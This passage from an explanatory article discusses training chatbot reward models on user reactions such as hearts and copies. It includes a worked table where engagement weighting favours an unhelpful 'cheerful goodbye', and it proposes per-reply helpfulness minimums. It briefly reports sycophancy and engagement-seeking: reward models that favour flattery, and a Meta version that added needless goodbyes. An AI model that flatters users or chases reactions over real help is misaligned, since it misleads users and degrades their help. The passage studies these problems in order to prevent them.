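However, the reactions determine only the product of p and t. If 1% of users copy a reply, perhaps everyone liked it and 1% copied it, or perhaps only 1% liked it and all of them copied it. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if it has already split the product into p and t correctly, which is the difficult part. Real reactions may also be much rarer than in their tests, where at least 10% of liked replies got one.

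ImplicitRM assumes that every reaction shows real approval, so a heart reaction to a flattering reply would still count in full. Correcting for who reacts can fix an average that angry users dominate, but a designer still can't tell from it whether the people who reacted were right to be pleased.

### Setting a minimum for helpfulness

In a weighted sum, enough hearts can make up for any loss of helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high, but they leave this for later work. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest a limit on behavioural costs as a next step.

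Suppose a chatbot can answer a message in three ways, and two reward models score each reply out of 10. The totals below use a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and three different weights on hearts.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Hearts | Total at 0.1 | Total at 0.3 | Total at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain answer | 8 | 4 | **6.0** | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| Warm answer | 7 | 7 | 5.6 | **7.0** | 11.9 |
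| Cheerful goodbye | 3 | 10 | 3.1 | 5.1 | **12.1** |

Each weight selects a different reply. If the designer instead requires a helpfulness score of at least 6 and then picks the reply with the most hearts, the warm answer is selected, and the goodbye is excluded however much weight hearts get. The designer still has to choose the minimum, and raising it to 7.5 would select the plain answer. But "no reply below 6" is easier to check against examples than a weight of 0.3.

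The minimum should apply to each reply, because very helpful answers can offset needless goodbyes in an average. An average can still be useful for approving releases. In Meta's experiment, the middle version would have passed a minimum average of 1.4, and the version that said goodbye most often would have failed.

How well a minimum helpfulness score works also depends on the reward model that does the scoring. Meta's helpfulness model was trained on annotators' comparisons, and Sharma and colleagues found that such comparisons can favour agreement over accuracy. If the model has learned that preference, flattering answers will meet the minimum as easily as good ones.
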